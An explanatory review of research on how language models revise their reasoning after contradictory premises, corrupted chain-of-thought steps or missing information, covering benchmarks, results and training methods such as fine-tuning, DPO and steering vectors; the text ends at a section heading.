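# Training language models to revise their reasoning after confusing or contradictory input

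## What it means for a model to revise its reasoning, and how it can be trained to

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it often writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before its final answer. While writing these steps, it may come across contradictory facts in the question, late evidence that conflicts with its earlier steps, or a mistake in its own arithmetic. To revise its reasoning, the model has to find what is wrong, change it and anything that depended on it, and leave the rest alone. Models do this unevenly, and researchers have tried several ways of training them to do it better.

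Here is a small puzzle. A box holds 12 pens, 5 red and 7 blue. Each pen costs 2 dollars, so the box costs 20 dollars. How much do the blue pens cost together, and how much change does a customer get from a 50-dollar note after buying the box?

Twelve pens at 2 dollars each cost 24 dollars, which conflicts with the stated price of 20 dollars for the box. A careless reply gives 14 dollars for the blue pens and 30 dollars in change without mentioning the conflict. A hedging reply gives the same figures and adds that some of the prices may be inconsistent. A good reply points out that 12 times 2 is 24 and corrects the change to 26 dollars. It drops the 20-dollar price because the word "so" presents that price as calculated from the other numbers. It keeps the 14 dollars for the blue pens because that figure doesn't depend on the price of the box. A very careful reply might add that if the shop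 discounts full boxes, the 20-dollar price is correct and the change is 30 dollars.

Without the "so", nothing in the puzzle would show which premise is wrong. The right reply would then be to explain the contradiction and ask the user which premise to keep, or to give both answers.

### Where the contradiction comes from

In the pen puzzle, the conflict is in the question itself. *Solving versus Verifying* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) builds more realistic cases of this kind from American tax problems. In one, Alice earned 39,212 dollars, her husband Bob earned nothing, and the couple file separately. The researchers then added a sentence stating that the couple file jointly. The case gives no way to tell which is true, so a model should decline to compute the tax. GPT-5 mini returned 6,621 dollars, the correct answer to the case without the added sentence.

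A contradiction can also arise after the model has drawn its conclusion, when new evidence comes in or old evidence is withdrawn. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) is about withdrawn evidence. Changing or keeping a conclusion as the evidence for it changes is called belief revision. Withdrawn evidence complicates this because the conclusion may have other support.

A user may object without giving an argument, as in "Are you sure? I make it 30." The user may still be right, so the model has to work out whether there is any reason to change its answer.

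Finally, the contradiction can come from the model's own earlier text. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) counts a reply as contradicting itself only if it makes two claims about the same thing, under the same conditions, that cannot both be true, and withdraws neither. In one of its examples, a reply to a sliding-block puzzle calls a block horizontal and later tells the user to move the same block as if it were vertical. A model that makes a mistake and then openly takes it back has self-corrected, meaning it detected and repaired an error in its own output, and this does not count as a contradiction. Models often fail to correct errors in their own text that they would correct in a user's message, which *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) calls a blind spot.

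The research literature more often sorts conflicts by where the two claims are located. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) gives the usual three categories: conflicts between the prompt and what the model learned in training, conflicts within the model's learned knowledge (it answers differently when someone rephrases the question), and conflicts between parts of the prompt. These categories help with diagnosis, but the last one would include the pen puzzle, a retracted report and a bare complaint about an earlier answer. Sorting by source separates these three cases, which each call for a different response.

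### Why a model tends to carry on from what it has written

The way these models generate text makes revision harder than it sounds. A standard language model assigns a probability to a text by multiplying together the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on all the tokens before it:

$$p(\text{text}) = p(x_1) \cdot p(x_2 \mid x_1) \cdot p(x_3 \mid x_1, x_2) \cdots$$

When generating text, the model picks a token, adds it to the text, and uses the result as input for the next pick, never erasing anything. *Diffusion Language Models* (2026) lists this as a known weakness of the design, because the model has to commit to decisions in order and cannot easily revisit them. The model can correct a mistake only by adding text, and the correction has to be a likely continuation of text that already contains the mistake.

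Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, showed that a model can commit to a wrong answer and then make false claims to justify it. They asked GPT-4 and ChatGPT yes-or-no questions that take several steps to work out, and GPT-4 opened with "Yes" or "No" about 96% of the time. In one example, it said that 9,677 is not prime, then justified this by factoring the number as 13 × 745, which is actually 9,685. When asked separately, GPT-4 seemed able to identify that 13 is not a factor. Over three sets of 500 questions, it recognised 87% of its own false justifications in a fresh session. Prompting the models to think step by step sharply reduced the number of wrong answers, but when GPT-4 still answered wrongly, it usually still followed its first false claim with others.

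A model's earlier mistakes in a long conversation also make later ones more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that paired common words with whole numbers, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. They rewrote the conversation history to make a chosen share of the model's past answers wrong. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 performed almost perfectly with a long, error-free history, but they too became less accurate when the history contained mistakes.

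Qwen3 models in thinking mode, which reinforcement learning has trained to reason at length before they answer, were an important exception in the same experiment. Their accuracy held steady even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may push a model towards getting the task right rather than simply continuing the text. Another possible reason they give is that the system deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works out each turn afresh. The experiment does not separate the two explanations.

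Models also tend to continue their own errors within a single chain of thought. In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026), researchers took failed attempts by Qwen3-4B at problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, cut each at ten evenly spaced points, and let the model continue 16 times from each cut. In the attempts they plotted, continuations from early cuts often reached the right answer, but past some point the success rate dropped sharply and stayed low. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) also states that a model that resumes from three quarters of the way through a flawed solution typically continues along similar wrong lines.

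Models can still recover from mistakes in their reasoning. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) restarted failed attempts from just before the first error and found that some could still reach the correct answer. This is limited evidence of revision, since the restart removes the error from the text. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) provides better evidence. It examined methods that save computing time by halting a model once its answer looks settled. When these methods halted a model on a wrong answer, the model would have corrected it in 42% to 55% of cases, depending on the method, if left to finish.

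### Four tests of reliable revision

To say that a model revises reliably is to say several things at once, and a model can manage one without the others.

To revise its reasoning after contradictory input, a model must first notice the conflict. Sadowski and Chudziak tested models on 108 tax cases with contradictory facts. When asked to solve the cases, the four most accurate models declined to answer at most 15% of the time, and 63–76% of the time they returned the answer to the unaltered case. When asked in a separate call only whether the facts were sufficient and consistent, the same models flagged 75–83% of the contradictions. They could therefore detect most of the conflicts, but the instruction to solve the case did not bring out that ability. However, the output format allowed only a number or a null, so a model may have noticed a contradiction and chosen one of the conflicting facts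 without reporting it.

The repair must also be correct. In *Clarification Is Not Correction*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) at Meta describe a user who asks for help polishing a memo for "tomorrow's review". The assistant assumes a board meeting. When the user explains that the memo is for an engineering postmortem, the assistant acknowledges this and adds root causes, but the result still reads like a board paper. The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash on tasks in which an ambiguous request was clarified later, and on versions in which the clarification came first. Pro succeeded 50.0% of the time when the clarification came first and 42.8% when the ambiguous request came first. Flash succeeded 55.4% and 45.7% of the time. Coding fared worst, with a 24% success rate compared with 69% for writing, and its outputs kept the most traces of the abandoned interpretation. An early assumption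 in code shapes interfaces and data structures, which are hard to change later. Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged the results, so the exact success rates deserve some caution.

Then there is selectivity: revising when there is good reason to and standing firm when there is not. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, supply a neat way to measure it. Let CL be the chance that a model keeps a right answer right when asked to reconsider, and CS the chance that it turns a wrong answer into a right one. Accuracy after reconsidering is then

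$$Acc_2 = Acc_1 \cdot CL + (1 - Acc_1) \cdot CS$$

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama3-8B first answered 71.0% correctly. When revising, it changed 8.3% of its right answers to wrong ones, a loss of about 6 points, and corrected 44.9% of its wrong ones, a gain of 13, to finish at 78.1%. GPT-4 Turbo started at 93.6% and changed only 3.2% of its right answers to wrong ones, but it had few wrong answers to correct and fixed about a quarter of them, so it fell to 92.1%. The more accurate a model is at first, the more selective it has to be about which answers it changes to gain anything. Prompting did not help much with this. A prompt that urged Llama3-8B to look for faults raised CS by 19 points on average but cut CL by 23.

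Finally, durability means that a trained correction still works in new subjects, in longer conversations and after further training. Researchers can easily neglect to test for it, because a test set that resembles the training data cannot reveal a failure. Sadowski and Chudziak cite a warning about a related skill: reinforcement learning can teach a model to decline unanswerable questions, but the skill carries over only partly to unfamiliar material.

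### Asking for a recheck

The obvious way to get a model to revise its reasoning is to ask it to, and by 2023 several papers had reported large gains from having a model review its own answer. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that some of the best-known gains depended on using the correct answer to decide when to stop revising. This kept the model from changing an answer that was already right.

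Huang and colleagues tested what they called intrinsic self-correction, in which a model reviews its work with no outside feedback, tools or new information. Each model answered a question, criticised its answer, and answered again. GPT-4's accuracy on a sample of 200 GSM8K questions fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, fell from 75.8% to 38.1%. The wrong options in that test tend to look relevant, and the instruction to find problems seems to have pushed the model towards a different option. The researchers thought the underlying problem was that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

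Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues reached a similar verdict, with some exceptions, in their 2024 survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* They found no convincing case of a model correcting itself through prompting alone on general tasks. Correction did work with reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running a piece of code, and on tasks where checking is far easier than solving. It also worked after fine-tuning on large amounts of data, often more than 100,000 examples. The main obstacle was producing good feedback, which models could generally use once they had it.

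### The training methods

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training of a model to reproduce example answers. For every token in an example, the training raises the probability that the model gives to that token after the ones before it. Zhang and colleagues suggested using this to teach backtracking, which means abandoning a line of reasoning partway and starting another. An example would contain a question, a wrong solution, a phrase such as "Sorry, that was incorrect", and then the right solution. Plain SFT on such an example has an awkward side effect, because it also trains the model to write the wrong solution. Loss masking removes it:

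$$L = -\sum_t m_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is all the tokens before $x_t$. The mask $m_t$ is 0 for tokens in the wrong solution and 1 for those in the correction, so the error stays in the model's context but the model is trained only on the correction. Yang and colleagues similarly gave the model the question and a first answer, right or wrong, as context and trained it only on the final answer. The trained models improved on both CL and CS, which prompting had hardly ever achieved.

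LoRA is a way to fine-tune a model with fewer computing resources. As *LoRA* (2021) describes, it freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. The model then uses $W_0 + BA$ in place of a weight matrix $W_0$, where $B$ is tall and thin and $A$ is short and wide. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives typical sizes of 4,096 by 4,096 for the weight matrix and 8 for the inner width (the rank). At these sizes, LoRA trains 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. LoRA determines which numbers change, and can be combined with any of the training objectives described here.

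Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. It does without the separate reward model that earlier preference training needed, as the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), who introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization*, minimise the average over all pairs of

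$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[g(y_w) - g(y_l)]\big), \qquad g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{ref}(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ is the rejected one. $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, $\pi_{ref}$ is a frozen copy from before training, and $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to between 0 and 1. The gain $g(y)$ is how much training has raised the log-probability of answer $y$. The constant $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from the frozen copy.

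The DPO loss measures change relative to the frozen copy, so it can fall without the model's behaviour changing. Suppose the preferred answer to the pen puzzle finds the false total and the rejected answer ignores it. The frozen copy gives them log-probabilities of −40 and −30, so it strongly favours the rejected answer. At the start of training the two models are identical, both gains are zero, and the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.69. After some training the model's log-probabilities are −38 and −33, so the preferred answer has gained 2 and the rejected one has lost 3. With $\beta$ = 0.1 the loss is now −log σ(0.5) = 0.47, about a third lower, but the model is still e⁵, or roughly 150, times more likely to write the rejected answer than the preferred one.

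Reinforcement learning (RL) lets the model write its own attempts, scores each with a reward, and makes high-scoring attempts more likely. In the form that Rafailov and colleagues set out, training maximises the average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta} \; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta \, D_{KL}[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{ref}]$$

The reward $r$ can come from a model of human preferences or from a simple check of the final answer. Reinforcement learning is attractive for training revision because the model practises on its own errors (on-policy errors), whereas SFT data often contain errors that researchers inserted.

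Steering vectors leave the weights alone. As a transformer, the standard design for language models, processes text, each layer reads from and adds to a running internal state, the residual stream. Researchers record that state on texts that show a behaviour, such as reconsidering a premise, and on matched texts that do not. The steering vector is the difference of the two means:

$$v = \bar{h}_{with} - \bar{h}_{without}, \qquad h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

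While the model runs, researchers add $v$ to the state with strength $\alpha$. If a state had only two numbers, and the two means were (0.9, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.4), $v$ would be their difference, (0.6, −0.2), and a strength of 2 would add (1.2, −0.4). *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) contrasts Activation Addition, which uses a single pair of prompts and adds the vector at one token, with Contrastive Activation Addition, which averages over many pairs and adds it at every token. The vector includes anything that differs between the two sets of texts, wanted or not. A large enough push in any direction might disturb a model, so *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compares its vectors with random ones of the same length. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) classes steering as a change made at inference time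 (while the model is in use). The model returns to its previous state once the researcher stops adding the vector.

### What reasoning models changed

The results of 2023 came from models that answered more or less directly. Reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, do much of their correcting within that chain without being asked, so a separate round of review may add less. In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tried a range of correction methods on both kinds of model and found that the methods gave reasoning models limited gains and took a lot of time. Their evidence is a little mixed, since DeepSeek-V3, which they count as a reasoning model, stayed close to its baseline, while the smaller QwQ improved on most of the test sets.

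*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) repeated earlier tests of intrinsic self-correction with five newer models and found gains on most tasks, so the blanket conclusion that it doesn't work no longer holds either. The gains were largest on logic problems where a model can easily check a proposed solution against the stated conditions. On these problems, a second look removed about two thirds of the errors on average, and Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%. Each model changed a right answer to a wrong one on at most 2.1% of all questions. On harder tests of reasoning and knowledge, the share of answers that went from right to wrong reached 13.25%. The strongest model tested, Gemini Pro, gained only a little on the harder tests, perhaps because it had already caught the errors it could on the first pass.

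A model can still fail badly at choosing when to revise. In Codenames, a word game with no single correct move, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns when asked to reconsider, and its score fell.

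## How current models handle contradictory premises and corrupted reasoning steps

Researchers can test how a model handles contradictions by writing a question whose premises cannot all be true, or by corrupting one step in a sound chain of thought and letting the model continue. Models recover from corrupted steps far more often than they report contradictory premises. Most of the evidence comes from small or older models. The newest models tested include GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.7-Plus. None of the studies covers the strongest public models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

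### Contradictions in the question

*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, 2026) tested whether models detect contradictions in a set of logical rules. It used sixteen downloadable models that each fit on one consumer graphics card. Seven were instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests and usually answer briefly, and nine were reasoning models. Each prompt listed some rules and a fact, then asked whether a statement was True, False or Indeterminate. The prompts used random strings instead of real names so that the models could not rely on knowledge about the world.

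With letters in place of the strings, a contradictory item looks like this: "If P then Q. If Q then R. If R then S. If S then T. If T then U. If V then W. P is true. R is false. Is U true?"

P and the first rule give Q, and Q and the second rule give R, but the last premise states that R is false. The rule about V and W is only a distraction. Islam and colleagues contradicted a middle link so that a model could not spot the clash by matching words in the question. At least one of four premises must be wrong: P, the first rule, the second rule, or the claim that R is false. If we drop the claim that R is false, U is true, but if we drop any of the other three, U could be true or false. The item gives no reason to prefer one repair, so Indeterminate is a sensible answer, and the benchmark counts it as correct.

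Islam and colleagues treated a model as reliable at a difficulty level if it got at least 95% of the items right, and they stopped testing most models once accuracy fell below that mark. All seven instruction-tuned models scored 100% on chains without a contradiction, even those with 128 rules. On the contradictory items, the five smaller models got none of their 40 items right. The two larger ones, Gemma 3 27B and Mistral Small 3.2 24B, were tested on 320 items each and got one right between them. These models usually just answered True.

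The reasoning models did better. The highest score was 72.5%, reached by both gpt-oss-20b and an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of the larger DeepSeek-R1. Qwen3.5-9B scored 42.5% and a version of Gemma 4 12B scored 7.5%. Some models did better when the contradicting premise came last and others when it came first, so its position does not explain the failures.

The near-zero scores probably make the instruction-tuned models look worse than they are. The right answer to every item without a contradiction is True, so a model that always answered True would score 100% on the long chains and 0% on the contradictory items. The instruction-tuned models' scores match this pattern almost exactly. The prompt did not tell the models to answer Indeterminate when premises conflict, and in classical logic contradictory premises imply every statement, including U. The instruction-tuned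 models also had at most 128 tokens for their output, while the reasoning models had 6,144 or more. The gap between the two groups may be due as much to these output limits as to training.

In an earlier test, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) told models how to respond to a contradiction. Their paper, *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, described a made-up map with relations that could not all be true. For example, a three-place map might put B 3 units east of A, C 2 units east of B, and A 1 unit east of C. The models had to say where one place lay relative to another, or answer "INCONSISTENT". GPT-4o flagged the contradiction in 15% of 380 questions, DeepSeek-R1 in 58%, o1-mini in 91% and o4-mini in 99%.

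GPT-4o may have struggled partly because of the geometry. On consistent maps described in the same way, it got about 72% of the relations wrong, while o4-mini got at most about 3% wrong. A model that cannot add up the distances cannot detect that they are inconsistent. A similar lack of skill would not explain the failures of the instruction-tuned models in the logic test, if their perfect scores on long chains reflect real deduction. All 380 map questions contained a contradiction, so the test does not measure how often a model would report a contradiction where there is none.

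Reasoning models did better in both studies, but training a model to reason may not help with every kind of faulty question. Sadowski and Chudziak cite AbstentionBench, a set of tests built around unanswerable questions, where reasoning training made models 24% worse on average at declining to answer.

### Questions with something missing

A question can also be faulty because it leaves something out. In *Beyond Solving Math Quiz*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025) made 1,311 incomplete mathematics problems by deleting either a premise or the goal from complete ones. One problem is to find a bicycle's speed in inches per second, but it includes no speed in any unit. The researchers tested five reasoning models from early 2025, including DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7. Given only the problem, the models asked for the missing information about 25% of the time. This rose to about 50% when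 the prompt told them to ask if they needed to.

On the easier problems with a missing premise, when models answered without asking for it, their chains of thought were 1.3 to 2.6 times as long as those for complete problems. In about three quarters of the failures by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, whose chains the researchers could read, the models tried to supply the missing premise themselves, for example by assuming a value. In roughly a fifth, the models wrote in the chain that they ought to ask. One such chain includes the sentence "If I don't ask, I might give the wrong answer" and a draft question for the user, but the reply still gives a final answer.

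Huang and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on about 10,800 DeepSeek-R1 responses that either solved a complete problem correctly or asked about an incomplete one. The fine-tuning helped but had a drawback. The results below are for the easier problems, when the model had permission to ask.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Asks when a premise is missing | Solves complete problems |
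|---|---|---|
| Trained on R1's replies only | 78% | 73% |
| Trained on R1's replies and chains of thought | 57% | 81% |
| Qwen's own reasoning model from the same base | 52% | 98% |

Model versions that were better at solving problems responded with questions less often. Three models are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern matters for training models to revise their reasoning, because training a model to always reach an answer may make it less likely to check whether the problem makes sense.

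Newer models seem to stop more readily when a fact is missing. In Sadowski and Chudziak's tax cases, the four most accurate models (GPT-5 mini, Qwen3.7-Plus, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5) generally declined to calculate a tax when the description left out a figure such as the taxpayer's income. The same models mostly did calculate a tax when the facts were contradictory, probably because a model can pick one of two filing statuses and ignore the other, but can't complete the calculation without an income. The prompt also offered an explicit way to decline, so the difference from the 2025 results isn't a clean measure of progress. The study also tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but they answered without a chain of thought and got only 30% and 18% of the ordinary cases right, so their answers to the contradictory cases are hard to interpret.

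### Errors planted in the chain of thought

In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) had a model write the first 100 tokens of a solution, used a different model to insert an error into them, and let the first model continue as though it had written the altered text. In one problem, Eliza earns 10 dollars an hour for the first 40 hours and 1.2 times that rate for overtime, and the model must work out her pay for a 45-hour week. The altered opening put overtime at 1.5 times the normal rate, or 15 dollars an hour. Llama 3.3 70B then pointed out that the problem says 1.2 and corrected the rate to 12 dollars, which makes the week's pay 460 dollars.

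Ordinary models did not reliably recover when the opening of their reasoning was altered. On GSM8K, an altered opening cut Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 96% to 43% and the much smaller Command R7B's from 88% to 11%. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 fell only from 96% to 89%. An early version of the reasoning model QwQ-32B reached 66% when the altered opening was originally its own, but 24% when another model had written it. Silver and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had tied the model's self-checking to its own style of writing.

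The most detailed test of reasoning models comes from von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* They used nine open-weight models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and only problems that all of them could solve. They cut a model's own correct chain at one of five points, from a tenth to nine tenths of the way through, and altered it there in one of seven ways:

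- Two alterations kept the content correct: a good step from another model, and a paraphrase of the whole chain so far.
- Two added noise: random characters, and a paragraph from Wikipedia.
- Three were misleading: a wrong step, a false mathematical fact, and the opening of a chain of thought on an unrelated topic.

Each model then continued each altered chain eight times, and the researchers counted a recovery if at least five of the eight answers were right. Most models recovered from nearly all the alterations. After a wrong step 30% of the way into a logic problem, the full release of QwQ-32B got 99.8% of its answers right. After five wrong steps, with some of its own reasoning between them, it got 99.1%. The smallest model fell from 63% after one wrong step to 46% after five.

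In one of the mathematics problems, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives a three-digit number that is 12 less than nine times the original. If the original number is N, then 500 + N = 9N − 12, so N is 64. The researchers inserted the false claim that nine times any two-digit number is 10 less than the number with the 5 in front. A 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 recovered by responding "Wait, no, that's not quite right", restating the condition from the problem and continuing.

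The recovery rates may somewhat overstate how well models recover from errors. The paper's example of a wrong step for this same problem is actually correct. It states that 500 plus the original number is 12 less than nine times the original. Another language model wrote the supposedly wrong steps, so an unknown share of them may have been harmless.

Recovery depended mostly on which model continued the reasoning. QwQ-32B recovered 97% of the time when it continued an altered chain from the smallest model. With an altered chain from QwQ-32B, the smallest model recovered 67% of the time, only slightly more often than with its own (65%).

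Paraphrasing lowered accuracy more consistently than any other alteration, even though it was meant to preserve the meaning. Normally, about 15% of the sentences in these chains express doubt about earlier steps. That share jumped after a wrong step or a burst of noise, then returned to normal within about five sentences. The paraphrases removed many expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style, expressing doubt in only about 8% of sentences. Seven of the nine models also wrote much shorter chains. This suggests that remarks such as "let me check" help a model correct itself. However, some paraphrases also lost content. GPT-5.1, acting as judge, found that 7% of a sample from the mathematics problems were not equivalent to the original.

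To test whether adding an expression of doubt helps models recover, von Recum and colleagues inserted "Wait" straight after each alteration on the logic problems. When the alteration was the opening of an unrelated chain of reasoning, this raised the recovery rate by 7 to 21 percentage points, depending on where the alteration came. When it was a wrong step, the rate rose by less than one point, because the models were already recovering from most wrong steps.

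Models also need extra text to recover. Excluding Phi-4-reasoning-plus, whose chains grew about fivefold even after a correct step, a wrong step lengthened the remaining reasoning by 9% to 32%. The Wikipedia paragraph added 53% to 167% for most models and 665% for the smallest model. An irrelevant search result could therefore add more text than a reasoning mistake, even when the final answer is right.

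### Which errors larger models catch

In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) compared kinds of error across a wider range of models. They gave 13 models the beginning of a GSM8K solution and asked them to finish it. They tested five kinds of alteration on 100 problems each, giving every model both a correct beginning and an altered one. The figures are accuracy with the correct beginning, followed by accuracy with the altered one.

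| Alteration | Average of 13 models | Ministral 3B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic | 96% → 78% | 80% → 22% | 99% → 92% |
| Changed units | 95% → 86% | 83% → 50% | 99% → 91% |
| False claim attributed to the problem's author | 96% → 94% | 86% → 79% | 98% → 98% |
| Missing steps | 95% → 93% | 78% → 63% | 98% → 98% |
| Irrelevant extra material | 98% → 97% | 99% → 93% | 99% → 99% |

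Model size helped most with wrong arithmetic. Aravindan and Kejriwal define robustness as accuracy with the altered beginning divided by accuracy with the correct one. Ministral 3B, for example, scored 0.22 with wrong arithmetic and 0.80 without it, a robustness of 0.275. Across the 13 models, a tenfold increase in size went with a gain of about 0.19 in robustness to wrong arithmetic, 0.07 for changed units and 0.03 or less for the rest. These estimates are rough because the sizes of the closed models are guesses. Differences between the best models are also uncertain with 100 problems each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each scored a point higher with the wrong arithmetic than without it, which is surely chance.

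The models' replies differ as much as their scores. In one problem, Mark has 14 buttons, receives 42 more and gives away half. The altered solution gives the sum of 14 and 42 as 54, and GPT-4o mini halved that to 27 without comment, although the right answer is 28. In another, the altered solution gives 40 dollars minus 7 as 89. Gemini 3 Flash called this a typo and used 33. Mistral Large also got 33, but redid the subtraction without mentioning the 89.

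A false statement can lead a model to a wrong answer even when the model doesn't adopt it. In one example, Ministral 8B had to solve a problem about someone who does 5 more squats each day, starting from a partial solution that had correctly reached 45. The researchers then added that the problem's author thinks 40 + 5 = 4. Ministral 8B ignored that sum but decided that it must have misread the problem, although its reading was correct and the statement gave it no reason to change it. It let the daily increase itself grow by 5 and answered 60.

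The test limits what the table can show in two ways. Some questions do not specify a unit, so a correct answer in seconds may be counted as wrong. The models also received the partial solution as part of the task, and *Self-Correction Bench* found that models often treat errors in their own text differently from errors in text they are given.

### Why a bad premise is harder to catch than a bad step

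In several of these examples, the models caught the bad step by going back to the question. Llama 3.3 compared the overtime rate with the one in the problem, and the R1 model restated the condition on the three-digit number. A step is supposed to follow from the question, so a model can check it by working it out again. But a premise is part of the question, so often the model can only compare it with the other premises, and a conflict may not appear until after some deduction, as it did between P and R. People who ask for a solution also normally expect the model to take the premises as given, so it has little reason to check them.

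The tax study fits this explanation, since the models flagged most of the contradictions when asked to check the facts. Sadowski and Chudziak used that result to build a simple safeguard, which runs the same check in a second call and withholds the answer if the model reports a contradiction. With the safeguard, all six models declined between 70% and 83% of the contradictory cases, and accuracy on ordinary cases fell by at most 5.1 percentage points. Because it needs no training, the safeguard is a useful baseline for training methods. A model trained to check premises while solving would not need the second call, but it should catch at least as many contradictions.

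However, some of the gap between how models handle corrupted steps and how they handle contradictory premises comes from the scoring. Mistral Large counted as having recovered when it silently replaced a bad step, but a model that silently picks one of two contradictory premises counts as having failed. Measuring the effect of this difference would require planting the same false statement once in the question and once in the chain of thought, then scoring the replies by the same rule, which none of these studies did.

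A model can check some premises against outside information. *RPCBench* (2026), a benchmark for recommender systems, separates requests that contradict themselves from requests that contradict the user's history or the data about an item. A model can compare a request with an item's description much as it compares a reasoning step with the question.

When the premises conflict only with each other, a model can test them with a separate program. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) presents Sequent-Prover-4B, a small model that works with Z3, a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. To decide whether a conclusion follows, the model uses Z3 to test the premises with the conclusion and then with its opposite. Consistent premises must be compatible with at least one of the two, so if both tests fail, the premises contradict each other, and the model confirms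 this by testing them alone. In the P-to-U item, Z3 would find the premises inconsistent with U true, with U false, and then by themselves.

The paper illustrates the method with two transcripts, which do not show how often it works. In one, Sequent-Prover-4B correctly reported that a set of 24 facts and rules about seven people was contradictory. In the other, on a problem about rabbits, squirrels and turtles, the model tested the premises together with statements it had added. When Z3 rejected the combined set, the model answered that the conclusion was uncertain, because the problem never states that rabbits and turtles are separate categories.

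## The same error in the user's message and in the model's own answer

In *Self-Correction Bench* (July 2025, since revised), Tsui measures models' blind spot for their own errors by putting the same error in either the user's message or the model's answer. If a model corrects the error in the user's message, it has the knowledge to fix it, so its failure to correct the error in its own answer must have another cause. This matters for training because teaching a model to use knowledge it already has may be easier than teaching it something new.

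### Measuring the blind spot

One of the simplest test items pairs the question "What is the answer of 1 + 1?" with the reply "The answer is 3." In the user version, the user's message contains both sentences, and the model responds to them. In the other version, the user's message contains only the question. The model's turn begins with the wrong reply, as though the model had just written it, and the model continues from there.

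Tsui built three datasets in this way. SCLI5 has 286 items as simple as the one above. GSM8K-SC has 1,313 school math problems, each with a solution to which a language model added one mistake. PRM800K-SC has 448 harder problems with more realistic errors. One is to count the ways five Democrats, five Republicans and an Independent can sit at a round table if each party sits together. The flawed solution uses 5!/2 = 60 orders for each party of five, when the correct number is 5! = 120, so its answer is 7,200 instead of 28,800.

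Tsui tested 14 open-weight models that answer without a long chain of thought. The table gives their average accuracy, including when Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's turn.

| Dataset | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's answer | Error in the model's answer, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 91% | 50% | 96% |
| GSM8K-SC | 88% | 18% | 80% |
| PRM800K-SC | 62% | 20% | 50% |

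The blind spot is the share of its expected corrections that a model fails to make when the error is its own:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy on own error}}{\text{accuracy on user's error}}$$

For example, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.556 on GSM8K-SC when the error was in the user's message and 0.363 when it was in the model's own answer. Its blind spot is 1 − 0.363/0.556 = 0.347, or about 35%. The standard release of the same model scored 0.652 and 0.019, a blind spot of 97%. The blind spot is zero if a model scores the same on both kinds of error and negative if it does better on its own. The average blind spot for the 14 models was 64.5%.

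The measure divides by accuracy on the user's errors, so it doesn't penalise a model for errors it can't fix in either position. It also doesn't show how many errors the model fixes. On PRM800K-SC, standard Llama 3.1 8B has a blind spot of 89%, but it corrects only 18% of the errors even when they are in the user's message.

The output limit alone doesn't explain why the models failed to correct their own errors. When Tsui raised it from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens on PRM800K-SC, no model's accuracy on its own errors rose by more than 3.4 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4, a closed-weight model from May 2025, had the same problem, correcting 99.7% of the SCLI5 errors in the user's message but 42.7% of those in its own answer.

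### Correction words and the effect of "Wait"

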